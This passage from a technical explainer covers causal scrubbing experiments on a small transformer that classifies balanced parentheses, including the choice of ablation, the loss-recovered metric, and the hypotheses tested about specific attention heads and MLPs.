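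By contrast, the component may never produce zero or its mean output. Suppose head 2.1 has one typical output for strings that pass the horizon test and another for strings that fail. The mean lies between them, and the final readout may never have received anything like it in training. Setting a large output to zero also gives the remaining terms more influence on the result, because of the final layer norm.

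A fixed replacement can also bias the result. If head 2.1's average output pushed the classifier towards "unbalanced", inserting it would help on the 74% of strings that are unbalanced and hurt on the rest. The measured effect would then depend on which strings the researchers tested, even if the head carried no relevant information.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives an invented example in which zeroing a component hides its importance. A model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but training with dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network) has led it to use M3 when M2 outputs zero. If researchers set M2's output to zero, M2 therefore appears not to matter. If they replace M2's output with the one it produces on another input, the model does not switch to M3, and performance falls.

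Not all later researchers have adopted resampling. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation, but lists work showing that results depend on the replacement value. The main experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) use zero ablation, although the researchers call zero arbitrary and repeat the experiments with means to check their findings.

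*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) draws heavily on causal scrubbing but uses mean ablation, because its circuits did not fully meet the stricter standard. In early experiments, the resampling condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The researchers think that moving activations off their normal range should hurt performance more often than it helps, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. Chan and colleagues object that nobody can be sure which direction the error goes in a given case.

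### From a loss to a percentage

Chan and colleagues ran each experiment on 2,000 scrubbed inputs and averaged the losses. They then converted the average into a percentage:

loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − intact loss) / shuffled loss

The intact loss is 0.0003, the network's ordinary loss on the random strings. The shuffled loss is 4.30, which the researchers obtained by randomly reassigning the network's outputs among the strings. The scrubbed loss for 1a is 0.52, so the formula gives 1 − (0.52 − 0.0003)/4.30, or 88%.

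Both baselines correspond to trivial hypotheses. In the first, I has a single node that computes whether the string is balanced, and c pairs it with the entire network. This permits swapping the network's output on one string for its output on another with the same label, which leaves the average loss unchanged. In the second, nothing in the network matters, so any output can replace any other. An explanation unrelated to the network's behaviour should score near this second baseline.

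We can check the shuffled loss with some arithmetic. With 26% balanced strings, a shuffled output comes from the wrong class with probability

2 × 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.385.

The network is almost always right, so its accuracy after shuffling should be about 61.5%, which matches the reported 61%. Nearly all the shuffled loss comes from the mismatches, so their average loss is about 4.30/0.385, or 11.2 nats (units of loss using the natural logarithm). This means the network typically gives the wrong label a probability of roughly 1 in 70,000.

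The standard error supports this. If 38.5% of the runs had a loss of 11.2 and the rest had a loss of zero, the standard error over 2,000 runs would be 0.12, which is what Chan and colleagues report. The scrubbed losses in the main experiments have smaller standard errors, between 0.03 and 0.07, or about 0.7 to 1.6 points on the percentage scale. A difference of one point between two hypotheses could therefore easily be noise.

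The network's extreme confidence sets the scale of the score. One percentage point is worth 0.043 nats, so a single mistake with a loss of 11.2 nats in every 260 runs lowers the score by one point. The same confidence means that a score of zero corresponds to a very high loss, 4.30 nats. A constant guess that 26% of strings are balanced would have a much smaller loss. Chan and colleagues chose the shuffled baseline anyway because they wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses, and a hypothesis with no information about this would permit any shuffling of them.

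They also caution that the percentage is a convenience for comparing losses and has little meaning as a fraction. In principle it can be negative or exceed 100%, but here it cannot rise noticeably above 100% because a loss cannot be negative and the intact loss is already almost zero. For the same reason, runs in which scrubbing lowers the loss cannot offset runs in which it raises the loss, as they could for a network with a larger intact loss.

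### Specificity, accuracy and comprehensiveness

Chan and colleagues used the score to revise their hypothesis step by step. They distinguish three kinds of revision, which affect the permitted replacements in different ways.

| Revision | Permitted replacements | Expected change in loss recovered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| More specific | more | usually down | Add that heads 1.0 and 2.0 use head 0.0's output at position 1 |
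| More accurate | some added, some removed | up | Replace the equal-count test with the start-open-and-equal-count test |
| More comprehensive | fewer | usually up | Add a path through head 1.1 |

A more specific hypothesis describes more of the computation or narrows the features that a component uses. In 1a, the whole computation that leads to head 2.0 runs on one string. If the researchers add the claim that only head 0.0's output and the first character matter to this computation, its other inputs can come from random strings. The score stays the same if the added claim is exactly right and usually falls if it is not. A more detailed explanation may justify a small fall.

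A more accurate hypothesis replaces a feature with one closer to what the network computes. Adding the first-character check to 1a excludes strings such as `)(()` from runs with a balanced reference. It also admits these strings for heads 1.0 and 2.0 when the reference fails the start-open-and-equal-count test. If the heads treat these strings as failures, the first change should lower the loss and the second should not raise it.

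A more comprehensive hypothesis includes paths that the previous version treated as unimportant, or restricts the replacements in some other way. For example, if the hypothesis included the suspected path from head 1.1 to head 2.0, the procedure would no longer replace the information carried along that path with information from a random string.

These differences make it misleading to rank hypotheses by score alone. The trivial hypothesis that treats the whole network as one unit recovers 100% of the loss without explaining any of the network's parts. We may learn much more about the network from a detailed hypothesis with a lower score. The score is most useful for comparing hypotheses that describe the network in similar detail.

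## Testing the final heads and the counting half

Chan and colleagues started at the network's output and worked backwards. Experiments 1a and 1b test which results heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 send directly to the final readout. Experiments 2a and 2b extend 1b with claims about where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count result. In all four experiments, head 2.1 runs on one complete string that has the same horizon-test result as the reference input, so none of them tests how the network computes that result.

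| Experiment | Hypothesis | Loss ± standard error | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the equal-count result, head 2.1 the horizon result | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | As 1a, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the start-open-and-equal-count result | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | As 1b, and that result comes from head 0.0 at position 1 and the first parenthesis | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
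| 2b | As 2a, and only the φ(p) part of head 0.0's output matters | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |

### 1a: equal counts only

With the swaps that 1a permits, the scrubbed model gave the wrong answer in 12% of runs. Even if these mistakes caused all of the loss, they would average only 4.3 nats each, compared with about 11.2 nats for a mismatch in the shuffled baseline. The scrubbed model was therefore much less confident in its mistakes. This makes sense if one or two of the terms at position 0 favoured the wrong answer while the others still favoured the right one.

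The loss was 1.31 when the reference input was balanced and 0.25 when it was unbalanced, so balanced strings accounted for nearly two thirds of the total loss despite making up only 26% of the data. Chan and colleagues describe the scrubbed model as very biased towards answering "unbalanced".

The two-test algorithm makes a bias in this direction likely. A string is balanced only if it passes both tests, so misleading evidence from one head can be enough to change a "balanced" answer to "unbalanced". Most unbalanced strings fail both tests, and one failure is enough for an "unbalanced" answer, so head 2.1 can often still produce the right answer when the evidence from heads 1.0 and 2.0 is misleading.

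### 1b: adding the first parenthesis

Hypothesis 1b changes only the feature that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry. The effect on the permitted strings depends on the reference input.

| Reference input | Strings for heads 1.0 and 2.0 under 1a | Strings for heads 1.0 and 2.0 under 1b |
|---|---|---|
| `(())` or `())(` | equal counts | equal counts and starts with `(` |
| `)(()` | equal counts | unequal counts or starts with `)` |
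| `()))` or `((()` | unequal counts | unequal counts or starts with `)` |

When the reference is balanced, 1b no longer allows strings such as `)(()`. The attribution scores led Chan and colleagues to expect this to lower the loss on balanced strings.

When the reference has unequal counts, 1b newly allows strings such as `)(()`. This would raise the loss if heads 1.0 and 2.0 gave weaker evidence of imbalance on these strings than on strings with unequal counts. Chan and colleagues found it hard to tell from their attribution plot whether that would happen.

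The loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65, and the loss on unbalanced strings fell from 0.25 to 0.18. About three quarters of the overall improvement came from balanced strings. The overall loss fell by 0.22, more than four times the standard error of the difference, so the drop is unlikely to be noise.

The small improvement on unbalanced strings may come from references like `)(()`. For these references, heads 1.0 and 2.0 received strings with equal counts under 1a, about three quarters of which are balanced at length 40. Head 2.1 alone then had to supply the evidence of imbalance. Under 1b, all three heads received strings that fail their tests.

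This result is stronger evidence for the first-character check than the attribution plot is, because the researchers changed the strings the heads received and the answers improved. However, they changed the strings for both heads at once, so the result does not show how much each head contributes.

The experiment also barely tested the newly allowed swaps. A reference with unequal counts usually fails the horizon test too, and head 2.1 can then produce the right answer whatever the other two heads do. The new swaps could cause a mistake mainly when the reference passes the horizon test and at least one of heads 1.0 and 2.0 receives a string like `)(()`. At length 40, both conditions hold in fewer than 2% of the runs with an unbalanced reference.

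Heads 1.0 and 2.0 could be responding to a horizon failure at position 2 and not to the first character, because every equal-count string that starts with `)` also fails the horizon test there. 1b would improve the score either way. The attribution results make a direct check on the first character more likely. Head 2.0 favoured "unbalanced" on the equal-count strings that started with `)`, but on only about half of the equal-count strings that started with `(` and failed the horizon test. A general sensitivity to horizon failures would not explain this difference, although a special sensitivity to position 2 might.

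### Why a score of 88% did not reveal the mistake

Chan and colleagues warn that nobody could have told from the result of 1a alone that its feature was wrong. The 88% score looked respectable, and they had no standard for how high a correct hypothesis should score. They had noticed the first-character check during their earlier analysis of the heads, and causal scrubbing then confirmed that including it helped.

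The score was high because the two features, equal-count and start-open-and-equal-count, nearly always agree. If the unbalanced strings came from fair coin flips at length 40, the features would differ on just under 5% of the dataset. The correct feature would therefore also have allowed most of the swaps made under 1a.

Redwood Research lists this among the method's general limitations. If two features agree on every string in the dataset, they permit the same swaps, so they get the same score. If they agree on most strings, using the wrong one may lower the score only a little. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation with the wrong feature could still predict the network's average loss on random strings quite well, but it would poorly predict the network's behavior on strings where the two features differ.

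As a remedy, Chan and colleagues suggest running pairs of experiments that differ only in whether one component is scrubbed. For 1a, researchers could scrub everything as usual in one experiment and leave head 2.0 running on the reference input in the other. They could then look for the replacement strings that raised the loss the most. Many of these should start with `)`, which would point to the missing check.

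This makes the individual runs more useful than the average. A list of harmful swaps may have an obvious pattern that helps show where a hypothesis goes wrong, which is hard to tell from a single score of 88%. A researcher still has to notice the pattern and propose a better feature.

### 2a: where the count result comes from

Hypothesis 1b doesn't specify how the earlier layers compute the count result. Hypothesis 2a adds the claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on their input at position 1. Under 2a, the important information in that input comes from the output of head 0.0 at position 1 and the embedding (the starting vector) of the first parenthesis.

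Causal scrubbing can now take these two sources from different strings. The table shows the choices for head 1.0 when the reference input is `(())`.

| Role | Example | Requirement | Does the network run on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| String that stands for head 1.0's result | `())(` | matches the reference on the start-open-and-equal-count test | no |
| Source of head 0.0's output at position 1 | `()()` | matches head 1.0's string on the same test | yes |
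| Source of the first parenthesis's embedding | `((()` | matches head 1.0's string on the first character | yes |
| Sources of head 1.0's other inputs | `)(()` and `()))` | none | yes |

The procedure makes the same choices separately for head 2.0. For head 2.1, it draws a string that matches the reference on the horizon test, and for the remaining terms at position 0, it draws a random string. Each run therefore combines activations from ten strings, five of them drawn without restriction.

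The string that supplies the embedding needs to match only on the first character. It can have unequal counts, as `((()` does, because under 2a the count comes from head 0.0. The first parenthesis's embedding normally also affects the output of head 0.0, so Chan and colleagues leave the paths through layer 0's attention heads out of this part of the hypothesis to keep the two sources from overlapping.

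Hypothesis 2a allows the information to get from position 1 of layer 0 to heads 1.0 and 2.0 by any route through the intervening components, including the MLPs. The experiment therefore doesn't test the claim that the MLPs turn a proportion into a pass-or-fail result.

The matching rule for head 0.0 also allows head 1.0 to receive inputs that indicate a pass when its string fails the start-open-and-equal-count test. For example, if head 1.0's string is `()))`, the string for head 0.0 must also fail the test, but it could be `)(()`, which has equal counts. The embedding must come from a string that starts with `(`. If head 0.0 computes the proportion accurately on `)(()`, head 1.0 receives inputs that indicate equal counts and an open first parenthesis, which together amount to a pass. At length 40, only about 7% of the strings that fail the test have equal counts, so this is unlikely to account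 for much of the loss.

The loss rose from 0.30 in 1b to 0.55 in 2a. The difference is about five times its standard error, so the added claims must be wrong or incomplete. Chan and colleagues conclude that 2a loses some explanatory power but is still a reasonable approximation, because it recovers most of the loss and is much more specific about the computation.

The write-up has small inconsistencies. It reports 88% for a loss of 0.55, but the researchers' formula gives 87%, and rounding does not explain the difference. The loss for 2b is 0.53 in the table but 0.56 in the text. One sentence describes 2a as an update of 1a, although the table and the rules for choosing strings show that 2a builds on 1b. The numerical differences are smaller than the standard errors and do not affect the conclusions.

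### How much depends on head 0.0

A score of 88% does not show that head 0.0 supplies the count result, because heads 1.0 and 2.0 might make little use of its output and head 2.1 might be responsible for most of the score. To check this, Chan and colleagues repeated 2a but took head 0.0's output on the paths to heads 1.0 and 2.0 from a random string. If that output didn't matter, the score should have stayed the same.

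The control recovered 84% of the loss. Chan and colleagues call this significantly less than the result of 2a and conclude that head 0.0 is important on these paths. But that conclusion rests on a difference of about four percentage points, or three if we calculate 2a's score from its reported loss.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. A score of 84% corresponds to a loss of about 0.69, or 0.14 more than in 2a. Chan and colleagues don't report the control's standard error. If it was about 0.05, the difference is only about twice its own standard error. This is reasonable evidence that head 0.0 matters here, but much weaker than the evidence for the change from 1a to 1b.

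The control does not measure the network's performance without head 0.0, because head 2.1 still ran on a complete string and could use everything head 0.0 had computed there. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also received the correct information about the first parenthesis. The horizon test and the first parenthesis are enough to identify most unbalanced strings, which helps explain why the score remained high.

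The loss was about 0.69 in the control, where head 0.0's output on these paths was random, and 0.30 in 1b, where heads 1.0 and 2.0 each ran on a complete suitable string. In 2a, where head 0.0's output was suitable but most other inputs were random, the loss was 0.55. A suitable output from head 0.0 therefore closed only about a third of the gap between the control and 1b, though the standard errors make this fraction imprecise.

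On this comparison, 2a identifies a real source of the count result but leaves out much of what heads 1.0 and 2.0 use. The 88% score overstates how fully 2a explains these two heads, because much of the score comes from parts of the network that 2a does not cover.

### 2b: the direction that encodes the proportion

Hypothesis 2b also specifies how head 0.0 encodes the proportion of open parentheses. Chan and colleagues split the head's output at position 1 into φ(p), the value predicted from its weights, and a residual. Under 2b, φ(p) must come from a string with the right result on the test of whether it starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and close parentheses, while the residual can come from any string.

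If later components got the count result from some other part of head 0.0's output, this replacement would destroy that information and the loss should rise. The loss was 0.53 or 0.56, essentially the same as in 2a. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that φ correctly describes how head 0.0 turns a proportion into an activation.

Replacing the residual with one from another string is also a fairer test than setting it to zero. φ leaves out the constant midpoint between the head's outputs for `(` and `)`, so every residual contains it, and the replacement keeps it. Setting the residual to zero would have removed the midpoint, and the loss might have risen only because later components depend on it.

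Chan and colleagues say that 2b should not make anyone more confident about which proportion head 0.0 computes on each string. Suppose the head produces the output for 0.55 on a string whose true proportion is 0.5. In 2a, this output could already replace the output on any other string that passes the test, so the error would have raised the loss there. In 2b, the error becomes part of the residual, and the scrubbed model receives φ(0.5) plus a residual from another string, which may contain a similar error. The errors need not change in typical size, so the loss can stay the same even if the head's proportions are often slightly wrong.

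The control for 2a also limits how much 2b can show. If all the useful information were in the residual rather than φ(p), a random residual would have much the same effect as a random output from head 0.0, and the score should fall to about 84%. The 2b score is closer to the 2a score, which favours φ, but even a completely wrong formula would have lowered the score by only about four points. The similarity of the vectors for each type of parenthesis, which Chan and colleagues measured directly from the weights, is probably better evidence for the encoding than this experiment.

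### A possible missing path through head 1.1

Hypothesis 2a leaves out the suspected path that carries information about some horizon failures from head 1.1, through position 1, to head 2.0. This path cannot affect head 1.0, because head 1.0 is in the same layer as head 1.1.

In 1b, head 2.0 runs on a complete string, so any information from head 1.1 comes from the same string as the count result. In 2a, the information head 1.1 collects from other positions comes from a random string. About 65% of the strings in the dataset fail the horizon test, again assuming length 40 and fair coin flips for the unbalanced strings, so head 1.1 will often receive a string with a horizon failure even when the reference input is balanced. If head 1.1 writes that failure to position 1, head 2.0 may push the output towards "unbalanced" even though its count result is correct.

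Chan and colleagues think this probably causes some of the increase in loss from 1b to 2a. If so, most of the increase should be on balanced strings. The loss by class for 2a would have been a simple way to check this, but they do not report it.

The same path could explain some of the loss remaining in 1b, but probably only a small part. With a balanced reference, 1b still allows head 2.0 to run on strings such as `())(`, which pass the start-open-and-equal-count test but fail the horizon test. At length 40, about 14% of the permitted strings are like this, and head 2.0 favours "unbalanced" on about half of them. This affects roughly 7% of the runs with a balanced reference, or about 2% of all runs, while the scrubbed model is wrong in 9%.

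Some of the other mistakes may come from the terms that 1b treats as unimportant. These include the output of the layer 2 MLP, which processes the residual stream after heads 2.0 and 2.1 have added their results. In the scrubbed model, the MLP's output usually comes from an unbalanced string. If the MLP normally strengthens the evidence from those heads, it will often push the model toward "unbalanced" when the reference is balanced. Chan and colleagues do not report testing this.

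If a hypothesis included the path through head 1.1, head 2.0 would carry more than the start-open-and-equal-count result, and the strings fed to head 1.1 would have to match on the horizon failures it detects. Chan and colleagues leave this to future work. They would first need to find out which failures head 1.1 detects, since head 2.0 responds to only about half of the horizon failures.

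## Testing the nesting-depth half, and both halves together

In experiments 1 and 2, head 2.1 always ran on one complete string, which left the network's computation of the horizon test intact. Experiments 3a to 3d break up that string to find out what head 2.1 reads at each position. For the counting half, they use hypothesis 1b again, so heads 1.0 and 2.0 each run on a complete string. Experiment 4 combines the detailed hypotheses about the two halves.

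| Experiment | Hypothesis | Loss ± standard error | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | Head 2.1 carries the horizon result (one complete string) | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
| 3a | As 1b, and head 2.1 reads only the horizon test at i from each position i | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | As 3a, but with the adjusted proportion instead of p_i | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | 88% |
| 3c | As 3a, and only three terms at each position matter, each from its own string | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 84% | 87% |
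| 3d | As 3a, and only the sum of those three terms matters | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 81% | 87% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | 82% |

### 3a: a separate string for every position

According to the informal account, the vector at each position i contains the result of the horizon test at i by layer 2, and head 2.1 checks whether any position has failed. If head 2.1 uses nothing else, its input at position 7 can come from any string with the right result there, and its input at position 8 can come from a different string with the right result at position 8.

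The procedure starts as in 1b, by picking a string for head 2.1 that matches the reference input on the horizon test. This string only fixes the length n and the result each position should have, and the network does not run on it. For each position i, the procedure then picks another string with the same horizon-test result at i, runs the network on it as far as layer 2, and takes the vector at position i. Head 2.1 reads these vectors together.

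Suppose the reference is `(())` and the procedure picks `()()` for head 2.1. This string has length 4 and passes the horizon test at every position, so 3a permits the following choices.

| Input to head 2.1 | String | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | `)(()` | p_1 is at most 0.5 |
| Position 2 | `()))` | p_2 is at most 0.5 |
| Position 3 | `((()` | p_3 is at most 0.5 |
| Position 4 | `(((())` | p_4 is at most 0.5 |
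| End marker | `))))` | length 4, ends in `)` |

All five strings are unbalanced, but each passes the horizon test at the one position it supplies. Under 3a, head 2.1 should therefore still favour "balanced". If the string for head 2.1 had failed the test at some positions, the strings supplying those positions would have to fail there too.

A string can supply position i only if it has at least i parentheses. In the example, a string of length 2 could not supply position 3, where it has its end marker, or position 4, where it has padding. Without this rule, head 2.1 could receive several end markers at once, which never happens in a real string, and Chan and colleagues did not want to make claims about such cases. They think a weaker rule might have been enough, but they didn't try one.

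### The end marker

The last row of the table has a stricter requirement because Chan and colleagues found that the vector at the end marker carries some information about the last parenthesis. A string that ends in `(` is always unbalanced, so this vector can give head 2.1 evidence of imbalance in addition to the evidence at position n.

They suspected this after replacing head 2.1's input at only one position at a time and looking for patterns among the replacement strings that caused a high loss. Making one replacement per run let them trace a high loss to a specific string, which would be hard with 40 replacements in the same run.

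The revised hypothesis allows the end marker's vector to come from another string only if both strings have the same length and the same last parenthesis. Two strings have the same last parenthesis exactly when they get the same result on the horizon test at n, because p_n is 1 for `(` and 0 for `)`.

This requirement lowered the loss by about two standard errors. If the standard error was close to the 0.06 reported for 3a, the improvement was about 0.12, or three percentage points. This difference could be partly noise, but the researchers also base the requirement on the pattern they found in the single-position experiment.

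### Why one stray signal can change the answer

Even with the end marker handled separately, 3a did much worse than 1b, with the loss rising from 0.30 to 0.97. On balanced strings it rose from 0.65 to 3.61. These strings make up about 26% of the data, so they account for about 0.94 of the 0.97, and the loss on unbalanced strings must have been close to zero.

The scrubbed model was wrong in 15% of runs. If nearly all of these mistakes were on balanced strings, it rejected more than half of the balanced strings.

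This result is lopsided because one convincing sign of failure, at any position, is enough for head 2.1 to favour "unbalanced". According to Chan and colleagues, head 2.1 can detect evidence of imbalance in some vectors even though the string passes the horizon test at that position. 3a treats these vectors as harmless and allows them in runs with a balanced reference.

The number of separate draws then makes the problem much worse. As an illustration, assume that 2% of the permitted strings carry a stray failure signal at the position they supply, and that one such signal always changes the answer. The chance of at least one in 40 independent draws is

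1 − 0.98^40 = 0.55.

An assumed rate of 1% gives a chance of 33%, and 5% gives 87%. These rates are invented, but they show how a rule that is right for 98% of strings at any one position could still lead the scrubbed model to reject most balanced strings of length 40. In 1b, the procedure draws only once per run for head 2.1, so small errors in the hypothesis have far fewer chances to affect the result.

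Chan and colleagues call causal scrubbing especially strict in this experiment, so the horizon test at i could still be most of what head 2.1 reads at position i, even with a score of 77%. The score also doesn't show how the network computes the test's result, because every vector in 3a comes from a complete run of layers 0 and 1 on some string.

### 3b: allowing for attention to the left

The researchers traced part of the problem to the attention that head 0.0 gives to positions before the query, which p_i ignores.

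To allow for this, take a query at position q in a string of n parentheses. Call positions 1 to q − 1 the prefix and positions q to n the suffix. Let p_prefix and p_suffix be the proportions of `(` in the two parts, so that p_suffix is the original p_q. If the head gives a share b of its attention to the prefix and spreads its attention evenly within each part, the proportion it effectively computes is

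p_adj = b · p_prefix + (1 − b) · p_suffix.

The value of b depends on q and n but not on which parentheses the string contains. Chan and colleagues calculated it for every position and length from the head's attention pattern. At position 1 there is no prefix, so b is 0. At every other position, b is smaller than (q − 1)/n, the prefix's share of the string. Each position in the suffix therefore gets more attention than each position in the prefix.

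The adjusted horizon test at q passes if p_adj is at most 0.5. Hypothesis 3b is the same as 3a except that it uses this test throughout.

The adjustment matters most when the prefix and the suffix are very different. Take `)))))))(`, and assume for illustration that b is 0.6 at its last position. The suffix is a single `(`, so p_suffix is 1 and the original horizon test fails. The prefix contains only `)`, so p_prefix is 0, and

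p_adj = 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.4.

The adjusted test passes. Most of the head's attention falls on the seven `)` to the left, which hide the unmatched `(`.

The string `(((())` shows the opposite error at position 5. Its suffix there is `))`, so p_suffix is 0 and the original test passes easily. Its prefix is `((((`, so p_prefix is 1. With the same illustrative b,

p_adj = 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.6,

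and the adjusted test fails.

Position 5 of that string is a `)`, and the analysis of head 0.0's attention covers only queries at `(`. But the same error can occur at a `(`. In `((()`, which supplied position 3 in the earlier example, the suffix from position 3 is `()`. The table includes this case with an assumed b of 0.4, because b must be below 2/4 there. It also includes `())(`, which has equal numbers of `(` and `)`.

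| String | Position | p_prefix | p_suffix | Assumed b | p_adj | Original test | Adjusted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `)))))))(` | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fail | pass |
| `(((())` | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | pass | fail |
| `((()` | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | pass | fail |
| `())(` | 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | fail | fail |

### The adjusted test still classifies every string correctly

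The algorithm still correctly rejects `)))))))(` even though its horizon test overlooks the last character, because the string also fails the equal-count test. Chan and colleagues prove that the two horizon tests agree at every position whenever the counts are equal, which is the only case in which the horizon test can decide the answer.

The proof compares p_adj with the proportion of `(` in the whole string. That proportion is also a weighted average of the two parts, with weights given by their lengths:

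p_1 = ((q − 1)/n) · p_prefix + (1 − (q − 1)/n) · p_suffix.

Subtracting this from the definition of p_adj gives

p_adj − p_1 = ((q − 1)/n − b)(p_suffix − p_prefix).

If the string passes the equal-count test, p_1 is 0.5, so

p_adj − 0.5 = ((q − 1)/n − b)(p_suffix − p_prefix).

The first factor is positive because b is smaller than (q − 1)/n. The adjusted test therefore fails exactly when p_suffix is larger than p_prefix. Since the weighted average of these two proportions is 0.5, either both equal 0.5 or one is above it and the other below. So p_suffix is larger than p_prefix exactly when p_suffix is above 0.5, which is when the original test fails. At position 1, the two tests agree because p_adj and p_1 are the same.

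For `())(`, the formula gives (0.75 − 0.6)(1 − 1/3) = 0.1, which matches the p_adj of 0.6 in the table. The verdict is the same as before, but the margin above the threshold has shrunk from 0.5 for the original p_4 to 0.1. Attention to the prefix makes real failures in equal-count strings harder for the rest of the network to distinguish from passes, but never hides them completely.

The proof requires the limit on b. If b equaled (q − 1)/n, head 0.0 would spread its attention evenly over the whole string. It would then write p_1 at every position, and no later component could recover the horizon test from its output.

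### Where the improvement comes from

With the adjusted test, the loss fell from 0.97 to 0.68, a difference of nearly four times its standard error, and the score rose from 77% to 84%. Chan and colleagues found that the loss fell specifically on balanced strings. The loss on these strings was at most 2.6 in 3b, because 26% of any larger number would exceed the total loss, so it fell by at least one nat.

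The attribution scores also support using the adjusted proportion. Head 2.1's score on a string is much more clearly related to the highest adjusted proportion in the string than to the highest p_i. The highest p_i is 1 even for the strings ending in `(` on which the head gives no clear signal.

The researchers attribute the better score in 3b mainly to cases like position 5 of `(((())`, where the original test passes but head 2.1 responds as if it had failed. They reject the explanation that the improvement comes from strings like `)))))))(`, where the original test fails and the head misses the failure. Hypothesis 3a allows `(((())` to supply position 5 in a run with a balanced reference. Head 0.0 writes a proportion above one half there, the MLPs may turn it into a failure, and head 2.1 may then favour "unbalanced" even if all its other inputs are clean. Hypothesis 3b excludes the string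 from that position.

Such a hidden failure can occur only in a string with more `(` than `)`. If p_suffix is at most 0.5 and p_adj is above 0.5, the prefix must have a higher proportion of `(` than the suffix. By the formula for p_adj − p_1, p_1 is then higher than p_adj, so it is also above 0.5. The string therefore fails the original horizon test at position 1.

This explains why the same flaw did little harm in experiments 1 and 2. When the reference was balanced, those experiments required a complete string for head 2.1 that passed the horizon test at every position, including position 1, so the string could not have a hidden failure of this kind. In 3a, the string for position 5 only has to pass at position 5, so it can have any number of surplus `(` to the left of that position.

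Such strings are common. If the unbalanced strings again come from fair coin flips, about 14% of the length-40 strings that pass the original test at position 21 have more `(` than `)` overall. If all of them could change the answer, 40 draws would almost always include one. The scrubbed model in 3a still accepted a good share of the balanced strings, so most of these signals must be too weak to matter or fail to reach head 2.1 clearly.

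Chan and colleagues also tried the adjusted test in experiment 1b, where the loss rose from 0.30 to 0.33. They do not consider the difference significant, but they had some reason to expect an improvement. When the reference is a string like `())(`, which has equal counts and fails the horizon test, the evidence of imbalance has to come from head 2.1. The original test allows that head to run on `)))))))(`, where it may provide no such evidence, and the adjusted test prevents this. They think references like `())(` are too rare for the benefit to show up in the average.

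The adjusted test closes a little over two fifths of the gap between 3a and 1b, so head 2.1 must still be responding to something that 3b leaves out. The formula for p_adj assumes that attention is even within each part of the string and uses the pattern for `(` queries at every position. Chan and colleagues suggest estimating head 0.0's attention separately for every position, which would make the hypothesis more accurate but harder to read.

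### 3c and 3d: more detail and a higher score

Chan and colleagues also tried to add to 3a the claim that the MLPs of layers 0 and 1 compute the horizon result from head 0.0's output. They split the input to layer 2 at position i into the terms that make it up:

x_i = emb + a0 + mlp0 + a1 + mlp1.

Here emb is the starting vector, a0 and a1 are the outputs of the attention sublayers in layers 0 and 1, and mlp0 and mlp1 are the outputs of the MLPs. Under hypothesis 3c, only a0, mlp0 and mlp1 matter. The procedure takes each from a separate string, and all three strings must have the right result on the original horizon test at i. The sum emb + a1 comes from a fourth, random string.

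Hypothesis 3d lies between 3a and 3c. It takes a0 + mlp0 + mlp1 from one suitable string and emb + a1 from a random one.

| Experiment | Strings per position | Terms from strings that match on the horizon test at i | Terms from a random string | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 1 | all five, from one string | none | 77% |
| 3d | 2 | a0 + mlp0 + mlp1, from one string | emb + a1 | 81% |
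| 3c | 4 | a0, mlp0 and mlp1, each from its own string | emb + a1 | 84% |

Both 3c and 3d had lower loss than 3a, even though they are more specific hypotheses that permit more replacements and so should have done no better. The drop in loss from 3a to 3c is more than three times its standard error. The drop from 3a to 3d is about twice its standard error, which is weaker evidence.

Chan and colleagues attribute the result to the same stray signals that caused problems in 3a. When all the terms at a position come from one string with a hidden failure, they can all add to the signal that the position has failed. When the terms come from different strings, several are less likely to carry a failure at once, so the other terms dilute the signal, sometimes enough that head 2.1 does not respond.

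A simple illustration shows how strong this effect could be. Assume that a0, mlp0 and mlp1 each supply a third of the failure signal, that head 2.1 responds if at least two of them carry it, and that 2% of the permitted strings have a hidden failure. If the terms come from the same string, the chance of a response at one position is 2%. If they come from three strings, it is

3 · 0.02² · 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012.

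Over 40 positions, the chance of at least one response falls from 55% to about 5%. The measured improvement was much smaller, so the network does not behave this simply. The random string for emb + a1 may also have done some harm.

Separate draws had the opposite effect when the researchers moved from 1b to 3a. Across positions, a single bad draw can change the answer, so more draws mean more mistakes. Within a position, the terms add up before head 2.1 reads them, so one bad draw among several good ones may have little effect.

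### The choice of random strings

The comparison between 3a, 3c and 3d also depends on how the procedure samples the terms that are unimportant under a hypothesis. In 3d, the a1 term at each position comes from its own random string. When Chan and colleagues instead used a single random string for a1 at every position, the loss rose.

If they had run only that version, they would have changed two things at once and couldn't have told which one affected the loss. Compared with 3a, a1 would have come from a different string than the other terms at its position, and from the same string at all positions. Drawing a1 separately at each position avoids this problem. They report that the choice made little difference in the other experiments.

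Redwood Research uses the parenthesis classifier as its example of why it matters whether unimportant activations are drawn together or separately. It considers both experiments reasonable but says they test slightly different hypotheses. Drawing the activations separately makes the hypothesis more specific. An informal account such as "a1 doesn't matter" usually doesn't specify which is meant.

### Why the researchers reject the higher scores

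Chan and colleagues do not accept 3c and 3d as better explanations than 3a. A hypothesis that allows the terms at a position to come from different strings also allows them to come from the same string. In 3c, one string with the right result on the horizon test at i can supply all three important terms, and it can also serve as the random string for the rest. Every replacement allowed under 3a is therefore also allowed under 3c and 3d.

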